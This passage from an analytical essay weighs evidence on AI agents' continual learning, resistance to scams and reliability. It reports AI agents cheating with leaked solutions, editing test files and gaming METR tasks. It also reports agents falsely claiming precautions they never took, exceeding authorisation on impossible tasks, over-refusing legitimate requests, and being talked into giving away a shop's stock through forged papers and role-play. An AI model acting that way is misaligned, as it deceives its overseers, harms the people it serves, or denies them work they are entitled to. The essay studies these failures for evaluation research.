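Other studies do compare agents with and without experience, and they mostly find a benefit. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models sequences of 100 tasks in each of five fields: law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skills for later use. Agents scored higher with experience in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, or in 14 when counting only tasks that produced a valid answer both with and without experience.

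The skills themselves added little. For two of the models in three fields, the average score was 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with past tasks and feedback in context, and 0.582 with a library of skills added. By Continual Learning Bench's formula, the past tasks and feedback gave a learning gain of about 22%. Skills tended to help when an answer had to match an exact format and to hurt on open-ended questions, perhaps because agents stuck too closely to earlier solutions. GPT-4o, by far the oldest model in the study, wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and reused them less.

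Some of the improvement may have come from learning what kind of answer scored well. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions with an exact answer rose from 0.32 to 0.86, and a few dozen tasks seem unlikely to have taught it that much medicine. Learning to meet a grader's requirements is useful, just as it is useful for a new employee to learn how the boss likes things done, but it is a smaller achievement than getting better at medicine.

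*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents that build machine-learning models, with 30 minutes for each task. Each agent worked both with and without its files and history from earlier tasks. All five found good solutions sooner when they kept this experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, experience gave them an average lead of 24 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with substantially better solutions when it kept its experience, by 7.6 points on average, and two of the strongest agents finished slightly worse.

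Experience therefore mostly helped agents produce a first working solution, and they didn't get better at improving it afterwards. That initial help would still be valuable to an employer with urgent work. The study's task sequences may have been too short to show a larger benefit, since each had only three to five tasks. The team also ran most comparisons only once.

In a smaller experiment, Qin and colleagues let agents pass on only written "insight cards" about earlier work. Relevant cards didn't reliably produce better final results than cards from an unrelated set of tasks. One very specific card led Sonnet to keep using an inferior type of model. These results support Patel's doubts about notes, although they come from only one sequence of forecasting tasks.

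There is better evidence for learning within a single long task. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 difficult projects, with feedback on the work they submit. On 17 of them, the researchers compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the best of the separate attempts. Having six attempts gave the agent more chances to get lucky, so the continuous run's higher score is good evidence that Opus 4.8 used what it had learned earlier in the run.

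The researchers also measured how much models improved in their first two hours on 18 projects where they had similar starting scores. The leading models' improvement doubled about every three months between September 2025 and the spring of 2026. Some of this growth must reflect better general problem-solving, which is hard to separate from learning when an agent works on one problem throughout. Still, sceptics who rely on a year-old model's results are probably underestimating current models.

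### When experience hurts

Benchmarks that reward learning contain something useful to learn, but ordinary work often doesn't, and material from earlier tasks can then make an agent perform worse. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta by having agents do up to 40 tasks in a row without clearing the session. The tasks came from two existing benchmarks, one for personal assistants and one for programmers. Each task could also be solved from a fresh start, so the team could compare the two conditions directly.

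On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well in long sessions as when starting fresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did become less consistent on the programming tasks. Its average success rate barely changed, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

Opus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek all took shortcuts when they had a history to draw on, writing up to 60% less and inspecting fewer files before making changes. This is sensible when an agent already knows the files, and Opus and GPT-5.4 generally did it without losing accuracy. But DeepSeek made broad changes too early, and it edited existing test files about ten times as often as it did when starting fresh.

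In one example, an agent wrote a script that fetched a user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, so it would miss any beyond that. The agent reused the script in later tasks without checking whether the user had more contacts. Across all three models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs that used scripts that checked they had retrieved everything. The limits may not account for the whole difference.

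A larger context didn't solve the problem. When Froger and colleagues let the programming agents keep up to 900,000 tokens of history (a token is a word or part of one), all three did worse than when they started fresh, and DeepSeek lost 15.1 points. But in *EdgeBench*, a larger context helped Opus 4.8 at every point in the 12 hours. This is probably because most of the history in one long project concerns the problem at hand, whereas most of the history after 30 unrelated bug fixes is clutter. A worker in a real job has both kinds of history, which complicates the reply to Patel that long context may be enough.

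Training can help models cope with long sessions. Froger and colleagues trained a small model on sequences of assistant tasks that followed a long earlier history, then tested it on the programming tasks, which it had never practised. Its score fell by 6.0 points in long sessions, compared with 21.9 points when they trained the same model on the same assistant tasks one at a time. One reason models handle accumulated experience poorly may be that developers have usually trained them without it.

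In a trial run of the same study, the researchers accidentally left the official solutions in the project's hidden history. The agents found them during the first tasks and were solving everything by the third. Agents that started each task fresh never found them. The researchers excluded this case from their results, but it shows that agents can learn to cheat over a long session in ways that short tests would miss, so testers have to watch for it.

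### What the tests leave out

None of these tests lasts nearly as long as a job. The longest runs in *EdgeBench* took 72 hours, and most of the other tests end after a few dozen tasks. A new employee works about 500 hours in three months. Agents work much faster than people, so the hours aren't directly comparable. But in that time an employee also sees priorities change, colleagues leave and old instructions lapse. Continual Learning Bench imitates this with a few planned changes. Nobody knows how well an agent's notes would remain useful after hundreds of unplanned changes.

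The benchmarks also provide little evidence about systems that keep changing their own weights. Asawa and colleagues didn't evaluate any, and *Continual Learning Exam* kept every model's weights fixed. If such a system appeared, testers would have to repeat its old tests regularly to see what it had forgotten, and recheck its safety. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warned that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore".

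The most important gap for judging general intelligence is the lack of data on how much people improve over the same tasks. Professionals wrote or reviewed the tasks in Continual Learning Bench and *Continual Learning Exam*, but neither leaderboard includes human scores for the same task sequences. Readers therefore can't tell whether a learning gain of 25% is far below human level or close to it.

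EBR-bench comes closest to a fair comparison, but it had only 13 human players, drawn from its makers' contacts, and some had played similar games before. It also measures learning differently for AI and people. Epoch AI compares separate AI runs with and without practice. A person can't forget the game and start again, so for people it compares the last two attempts with the first two. The players knew their first attempts wouldn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement, though Epoch AI saw no sign that anyone had held back.

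Recruiting more people would not be especially expensive. At $30 an hour, a player who used all 60 hours would be paid $1,800 before bonuses. Researchers could recruit beginners, record every attempt, and then give each person a different but equally difficult game to measure how much of the improvement carries over.

An employer could run a similar test on real work. After an agent has spent three months in a job, the employer would give the next week's tasks to both that agent and a fresh copy with no notes or history. If the experienced agent did no better, Patel would be right about that job. If it did much better, the employer could compare its progress with that of a person who started the same day.

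## Can AI tell when it is being deceived?

Experience makes an agent better at its job only if what it learns is true. In the bookkeeping example, a theatre club's treasurer told the agent that refunds for cancelled shows never have receipts. If that message had come from someone stealing from the club, an agent that remembered and applied it perfectly would help hide the theft every month.

A club's bookkeeper might get a message, apparently from the treasurer, asking them to ignore missing receipts. A good bookkeeper might wonder why anyone would want that and whether the treasurer really sent the message, and could then ask the club's chair, whom the sender doesn't control. People use the same skills to judge a job reference or a salesman's promises, so they are plausibly part of general intelligence. Memorised knowledge is a poor substitute for these skills, because swindlers change their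 stories when the old ones stop working.

One objection is that resisting deception is a matter of security, not intelligence. Banks don't expect every clerk to spot every liar, so they require a second signature on large payments. Intelligent people also often fall for lies. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of scams aimed at AI agents, cites official figures that put Americans' reported fraud losses at about $16 billion in 2025. Even a warning may not help much, since the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's Turing test knew that one partner was a machine, and GPT-4.5 could still fool them most of the time.

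An AI could have general intelligence and still fall for some scams. But if it accepts stories that hardly any adult would believe, or can't tell evidence supplied by a liar from independent evidence, a sceptic has found the kind of task Chollet asks for, one that is easy for people and hard for AI.

### The shop that gave away its stock

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while people did the physical work.

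Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, customers talked it into many discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube, and it sold other metal cubes at a loss. An employee asked why it gave staff a 25% discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Asking for a discount isn't deception, but an agent that gives in so easily is an obvious target for people who lie.

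Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what each item had cost, and it had instructions to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. It also reported to a second agent, a chief executive called Seymour Cash. Weekly losses became rare. Cash probably contributed little to this, because it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic also mentions that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which may have made Claudius's task easier.

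Claudius was still gullible. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted this, and soon announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected as the actual chief executive.

In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both versions for three weeks, as Joanna Stern described in an article that To Vima republished. Deception can reach an agent through a false claim from a user, false material in a document or website, or manipulation over a long conversation, and the journalists used all three.

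One journalist made up a company rule, told the first version of Claudius that it was breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. Another journalist, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it announced a free-for-all. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away. By then it was over $1,000 in the red.

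The second version rejected requests for lower prices for a while. Then Long forged company papers in which a board suspended Cash's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash about them, Cash eventually accepted them, and everything was free again.

A human manager would probably have phoned the owner before giving away the stock. But few human managers face nearly 70 journalists competing to trick them, and this model had fewer safeguards than the public versions of Claude. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals as its context filled up. Anthropic also suspects that models make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice because they were trained to be helpful.

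Kapoor and colleagues point out that an evaluation of this kind has a sample size of one. Claude has improved a great deal since 2025, and Andon Labs has now given a Claude-based agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a real shop in San Francisco. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' simulated version, in which an agent runs a vending business for a year and deals with some adversarial suppliers. That test is repeatable, but its headline score covers the whole business, so it can't show how much an agent lost through deception.

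### Two simulated tests of fraud

In November 2026, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology released *SEA*, which they designed to measure deception separately. An agent manages the messages, accounts and devices of a fictional person, using more than 30 simulated apps. A second AI, GPT-5.4, poses as someone such as a relative or colleague and tries to get money or passwords from the agent. This is social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring someone into a harmful action or disclosure. The attacker can only send messages and can't alter the agent's instructions.

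The benchmark has 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, based on real fraud cases and developed with advice from anti-fraud specialists. The agent fails if it transfers money or gives away sensitive information, so it can pass without recognising the scam.

The test has four levels of difficulty. At the first two, the agent can contact the supposed relative, who truthfully denies the story. At the third, the attacker knows much more about the victim and nobody answers the agent's calls. At the fourth, accomplices answer and confirm the lie.

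The table shows how often the attacks succeeded and the results on 40 legitimate requests in Chinese. "Safety rules" means the team added five explicit rules to the agent's instructions.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, Chinese | Attacks that succeeded, English | Legitimate requests completed | Completed after checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
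| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 43.1% | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 40.6% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | 50.0% | 95.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 38.8% | 87.5% | 10.0% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | 39.4% | 90.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 53.7% | 100% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 95.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Seed-2.0 | 79.4% | 94.4% | 100% | 0% |
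| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 90.0% | 100% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with safety rules | 0.6% | 16.3% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| GLM-5 with safety rules | 36.9% | 35.0% | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 38.8% | 41.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-6's lead over GPT-5.4 amounts to two tasks out of 160, which could easily be luck.

In the same month, the same team's *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) added forged images, documents, websites, apps and videos. It has 608 tasks built from 152 scenarios, with similar levels of difficulty and the same definition of failure. The last column shows how many of the verifiable points an agent verified.

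| Model | Attacks that succeeded, Chinese | Attacks that succeeded, English | Checks made, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.9% | 5.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.7% | 13.4% | 70.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% | 10.3% | 50.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23.7% | 17.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 29.1% | 18.8% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.8% | 34.2% | 53.5% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 36.7% | 22.6% | 77.2% |

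The lower rates in the second table don't prove that newer models are harder to fool, because that benchmark used different tasks and a different attacker model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Neither benchmark includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The two benchmarks also share authors and much of their design, so they don't independently confirm each other.

### Why checking often failed

In *SEA*, the agents' standard instructions were to verify suspicious requests through independent channels, but the 11 models made only about 14.5% of the possible checks on the Chinese tasks. Some agents claimed to have taken precautions that they hadn't, such as calling the police.

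Agents in *Multimodal-SEA* checked much more, but checking didn't reliably protect them. Qwen 3.8 Flash made more checks than any other model on the Chinese tasks and still failed 29.1% of those tasks, while Claude Opus 5 made fewer checks and failed 8.9%.

Checking a story helps only if the attacker doesn't control the answers. In one *SEA* conversation, DeepSeek-v4 contacted all five available sources about a supposed medical emergency, and accomplices confirmed the story every time. The model then made six payments totalling $6,550. Many careful people would also have paid after hearing the same story from everyone they could reach.

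In a travel scam in *Multimodal-SEA*, GPT-5.6 Sol received a screenshot, a brochure, an app and a website that all described the same holiday offer. It treated their agreement as support for the offer, even though all four came from the attacker. Across 86 scenarios where the agent couldn't get independent confirmation, adding forged material like this raised the average attack success rate from 19.9% to 29.2%, although the agents made more checks.

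### Did the agents buy safety by refusing?

An agent that refuses every request can't lose any money, but it is useless. On the Chinese part of *SEA*, GPT-5.4 refused 45% of the legitimate requests, even though it could confirm that they were genuine, and completed only 27.5%. The team didn't report this test for GPT-6, so the results don't show how much of its low failure rate came from refusing too often.

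In *Multimodal-SEA*, the safest model, Claude Opus 5, refused 32.1% of the legitimate requests after verification had shown they were genuine. MiniMax-M3 refused 51.2%. No model completed more than 67.9% of them.

The ranking changes when we count failures to complete legitimate requests as well as successful scams. In *SEA*, Kimi 2.5 fell for twice as many Chinese attacks as GPT-5.4, but it completed 95% of the legitimate requests. Its responses to scams and legitimate requests differed much more than GPT-5.4's did, as we would expect if it were better at telling them apart. However, it never checked a legitimate request before completing it, and tone offered an easier way to distinguish the two. The legitimate requests were for reasonable amounts and used no urgency or emotional pressure. An agent could therefore do well by distrusting anyone who sounded desperate, but it would then refuse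 genuine pleas for help, such as one from a daughter who had lost her purse abroad.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) describes agents that handled a similar problem badly. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had their own email accounts, files and access to the chat app Discord. One researcher, pretending to be the owner of two agents named Doug and Mira, emailed them that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, immediately called this social engineering and refused to cooperate.

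Doug and Mira were right to distrust the email, but for poor reasons. To check it, they asked the owner's Discord account, which the email said an impostor controlled, and accepted the reply "I am still me, your creator" as proof. Mira listed a real compromise as one possibility, but neither agent seriously considered it. When the sender offered other proof of identity, Doug answered that this would be "letting you define what counts as proof". The point is sound, but it would have left a genuine owner with no way to regain the agents' trust. Shapira and colleagues remark that a typical person with little security awareness might make the same mistake.

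Other results from the study were mixed. Mira had complied with a suspicious request from a researcher. Doug later noticed that the researcher had made the same request to both agents and warned Mira, which agreed to be stricter. But another agent, Ash, which ran on Kimi K2.5, believed someone impersonating its owner and sent its contacts an urgent warning about a dangerous man. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often agents detect or miss deception.

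### Is this a lack of intelligence or a lack of training?

The strongest evidence for the security view is that resistance to deception can improve greatly without any gain in general ability. Giving GPT-5.4 five safety rules cut its failure rate on the Chinese part of *SEA* from 18.1% to 0.6%. Since a reminder was enough, the model probably already had much of the necessary understanding.

He and his colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that had failed most of the tasks. An AI attacker wrote scams, tried them on the model and revised them based on the results. Training rewarded the model for checking claims and resisting pressure, and penalised it for dangerous actions. The model also practised on genuine requests so that it wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Afterwards, its failure rate on the English tasks was 41.3%, about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable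 model. Its score on a mathematics test hardly changed, from 87.4 to 86.6.

The training tasks were separate from the 320 test tasks, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. But training and testing used the same simulated world and attacker model. Nobody knows how well the model would resist a different attacker, or a kind of fraud outside the benchmark's domains.

Some of this resistance seems shallow. When attackers added text that imitated instructions to the agent, GPT-5.4's failure rate with the safety rules rose from 0.6% to 45.0%. Similar rules cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Chinese part of *Multimodal-SEA* from 34.8% to 10.8%, but the share of deceptive material that it didn't identify as fake rose from 50.4% to 63.5%. Part of that rise may be harmless, because an agent that is already refusing has less reason to comment on a forged document. Still, the rules seem to have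 made the model more careful about acting without making it better at spotting lies.

Failure rates also varied by subject. In *Multimodal-SEA*, 35.7% of English-language attacks involving charities succeeded, compared with 5.7% of those involving shopping. *Multimodal-SEA* suggests that the models had seen fewer charity frauds in training. If so, the models rely heavily on recognising familiar scams. An agent that understood why a stranger might lie about a parcel should also suspect that a stranger might lie about an orphanage. People also find unfamiliar scams harder to detect, so the variation doesn't prove that this weakness is unique to AI.

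The most informative deception test for judging general intelligence would use kinds of deception invented after a model's training ended. Developers could achieve low failure rates on familiar scams with enough practice material and strict rules, though those low rates are still valuable to anyone who gives an agent access to a bank account.

### What would a fair comparison with people require?

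The main results of both benchmarks cover only AI models, so they don't show how often people are deceived. The $16 billion in reported fraud losses doesn't show this either, because it measures the damage and not the share of attempts that succeeded. The Turing test does give a rate, but the interrogators had only a short conversation to go on and couldn't check anything with a third party.

A fair study would ask people to act as assistants to the same fictional user, with the same messages, apps, background information and instructions. It should include both ordinary adults and people who handle such requests at work, such as bank staff. Most requests should be genuine, as in real life, and some of those should be urgent and strange. Participants would know they were in a study, but not which requests were attacks. Their pay should depend on completing genuine requests as well as avoiding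 losses, since otherwise the sensible strategy would be to refuse everything. Human attackers should run some of the scams, because an AI attacker may be unusually good or bad at fooling other AI systems.

The researchers would then have to report how often both people and AI lose money to attacks and how often they fail to complete genuine requests. If bank staff lost money on 5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the genuine requests, every model in the two tables would perform well below a competent human assistant. If ordinary adults lost money on a third of the attacks, Claude Opus 5 would already be harder to deceive than most of them, and sceptics would have to focus on how often it refuses people who are telling the truth.

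## How often does AI make mistakes, and does it recover from them?

An AI agent can lose a theatre club's money without being swindled, for instance by misreading a date and paying the same invoice twice. If it gets every foreign invoice wrong and everything else right, the treasurer can handle the foreign ones herself, but if the same number of mistakes could be anywhere, she has to check all its work.

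### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score can't distinguish between these two agents. They took four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and measured each one separately.

| Dimension | How the team measured it | What the newest models did |
|---|---|---|
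| Consistency | Ran every task five times and compared the outcomes, the actions and the cost | Outcomes still varied a lot from run to run |
| Robustness | Rephrased the instructions, reformatted the data and made tools fail | Coped well with new formats and failed tools, less well with rephrasing |
| Predictability | Asked the agent after each task how confident it was, from 0 to 100 | Judged their overall success rate better, but often couldn't tell which tasks they had failed |
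| Safety | Had another AI model look for broken rules and grade the harm | Broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not GPT-6 Astra or later models. The models worked on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

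This slow progress is partly due to how the team calculated overall reliability. Two-ninths of the score depends on coping with failed tools and reformatted data, where most models were already close to the maximum. Another two-ninths depends on taking similar steps and spending similar amounts each time, which many users wouldn't care about if the result was right.

Consistency of outcomes is better evidence because it matters to nearly every user and still has plenty of room to improve. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then average across tasks. An agent scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, but only 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The newest models did only modestly well on this measure, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest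 that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

Inconsistency matters most when an agent has to do the same job repeatedly. Suppose a bookkeeping agent has a 90% chance of paying a supplier correctly each week. If the weeks are independent, the chance of eight correct payments in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. But if the agent always pays the same nine out of every ten suppliers correctly and always gets the tenth wrong, its accuracy is still 90%, and 90% of suppliers will receive eight correct payments in a row.

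### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of how success changes with the length of a task is METR's time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, and this average becomes the length of the task. METR then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results:

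log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. A higher α means a more capable agent, and β sets how much its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may work for much less than two hours. METR also warns that its professionals were new to each task, so two hours of their work is closer to a new employee's output in that time than to an experienced colleague's.

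GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by early March, and that she considered her forecast much too conservative.

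METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, assessed the public models and added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

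### How precise are the horizons?

The update's full title adds that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure", as METR's earlier results show. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's previous set would take a person eight hours or more, so METR (2026) warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some attempts, and its estimated 50% horizon depended heavily on how those attempts were scored. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does. It rose to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, when METR left those attempts out, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

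The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The choice of statistical method also affects the results, especially for the latest models. When METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake in March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

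The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum user's reanalysis of the data, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could more than double or halve the horizons. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change how fast they improve. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could affect the doubling time.

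### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Many employers would want an agent to succeed far more than half the time. The simplest way to estimate a horizon for higher success rates is to assume that the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of human work. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h). On this assumption, a 10-hour horizon at 50% implies a horizon of about 3.2 hours at 80% and about 9 minutes at 99%.

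GPT-5's results don't fit the constant-risk assumption. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of forum posts. The table compares this with the constant-risk prediction. The table's last figure is only an illustration, because it extends METR's curve well beyond the two published horizons.

| Success rate | 10-hour horizon, constant risk | GPT-5, constant risk | GPT-5, METR's curve |
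|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 2 minutes | About 30 seconds |

GPT-5 did worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than it would have if its risk of failure were constant throughout a task. For a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, a constant risk would mean a 6% chance of success, while METR's curve predicts about 24%.

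This is probably because tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third and failed in all six on another third. If each run had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on only one task in 64. So most of its failures on these tasks were evidently not random slips.

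The time a task takes humans is an especially poor guide to its difficulty for AI when the task is short. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, whereas moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this range, so it is particularly imprecise. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

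Horizons also look much shorter for real work than for benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Naam estimates from other benchmark scores that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September. He calculates that this was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon at Google (about 9 minutes).

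The comparison is rough, since 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and not a METR measurement. Some of the work may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But even if he has overstated the gap tenfold, it is still more than a factor of 13. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier ones. An employer therefore couldn't necessarily hand a week's work to an agent with a horizon of a working week.

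### Does AI know when it doesn't know?

Some mistakes are hard to catch because they look like facts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report for the Australian government in which the consultancy Deloitte cited works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court. The errors apparently came from AI.

Ordinary scoring rewards this kind of guessing. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. One guesses the other 40 and gets eight right, so it scores 68. The other responds "I don't know" to those 40 and scores 60. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guesser's score falls to 36 and the other model's stays at 60. Under that rule, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. A three-point penalty would raise the threshold to 75%.

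Rabanser and colleagues used a similar penalty, called the Brier score, for confidence. An agent that reports 90% confidence and is wrong loses 0.81 points, while one that reports 10% confidence and is wrong loses 0.01. To score well, an agent needs both calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination is more confident about the tasks it got right than about those it got wrong. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the mistakes.

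Newer models were clearly better calibrated, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, perhaps because the simulated customers' replies gave the agents some idea of how they were doing. It didn't improve noticeably on GAIA, where agents search the open internet for answers, and some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. Good calibration doesn't help much with invented facts, because a lawyer who knows that 5% of an AI's citations are false still has to check every one. However, the team relied on the agents' self-reports, and a separate checking system might find more of the errors.

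Pan and colleagues say it should count as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and asks for human review. That makes sense when the system couldn't have answered the question, but testers also have to count the times it gives up unnecessarily, as some models did when they refused genuine requests in the fraud tests.

### Does it notice and correct its mistakes?

If an agent takes 100 steps and has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each one, it will finish the task 37% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten of those mistakes, it will finish 90% of the time. Learning to recover can therefore raise the completion rate as much as making 90% fewer mistakes.

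Failed tool calls are the easiest problem for an AI agent to notice, because they usually produce an error message. Rabanser and colleagues introduced faults into 20% of tool calls, including timeouts, refused connections and incomplete data, and most models scored almost as well as before. This is weaker evidence of recovery than it seems, because in the published pseudocode the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it sends the agent an error. The retries have a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about a tenth of the faults would remain after all three, and an agent would see an error on roughly 2% of its calls.

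Wrong assumptions are harder to notice because they don't produce error messages. The early 2026 agents tested in Continual Learning Bench kept their wrong assumptions even after feedback. GPT-6 Astra came close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which it could hardly have done without correcting many wrong guesses. However, the test's games respond to every move immediately and by fixed rules, which makes a wrong guess much easier to discover than in most jobs.

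Similar evidence suggests that agents can repair their own earlier mistakes. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. An agent that finishes a week's worth of such work has almost certainly repaired many of its own errors. But in programming, an agent can run its code to see whether it works. In Meta's study of long sessions, the script that stopped after 130 contacts ran without an error, so the agent had to notice the problem on its own.

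Testers could directly measure how well an agent recovers from mistakes by planting some in its earlier work. For example, they might change one line of a bookkeeping agent's notes in half of the runs, so that the notes counted refunds as income. They would then record how often the agent noticed the mistake, whether it also corrected the reports that depended on it, and how often it wrongly changed notes that were correct. People could take the same test with notes they had written themselves.

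Sometimes an AI should stop and report that a task can't be done. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large reduction in a dangerous kind of failure, though OpenAI designed the test and the figures don't show how often Astra gave up on tasks that were possible.

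### Do odd errors show a lack of understanding?

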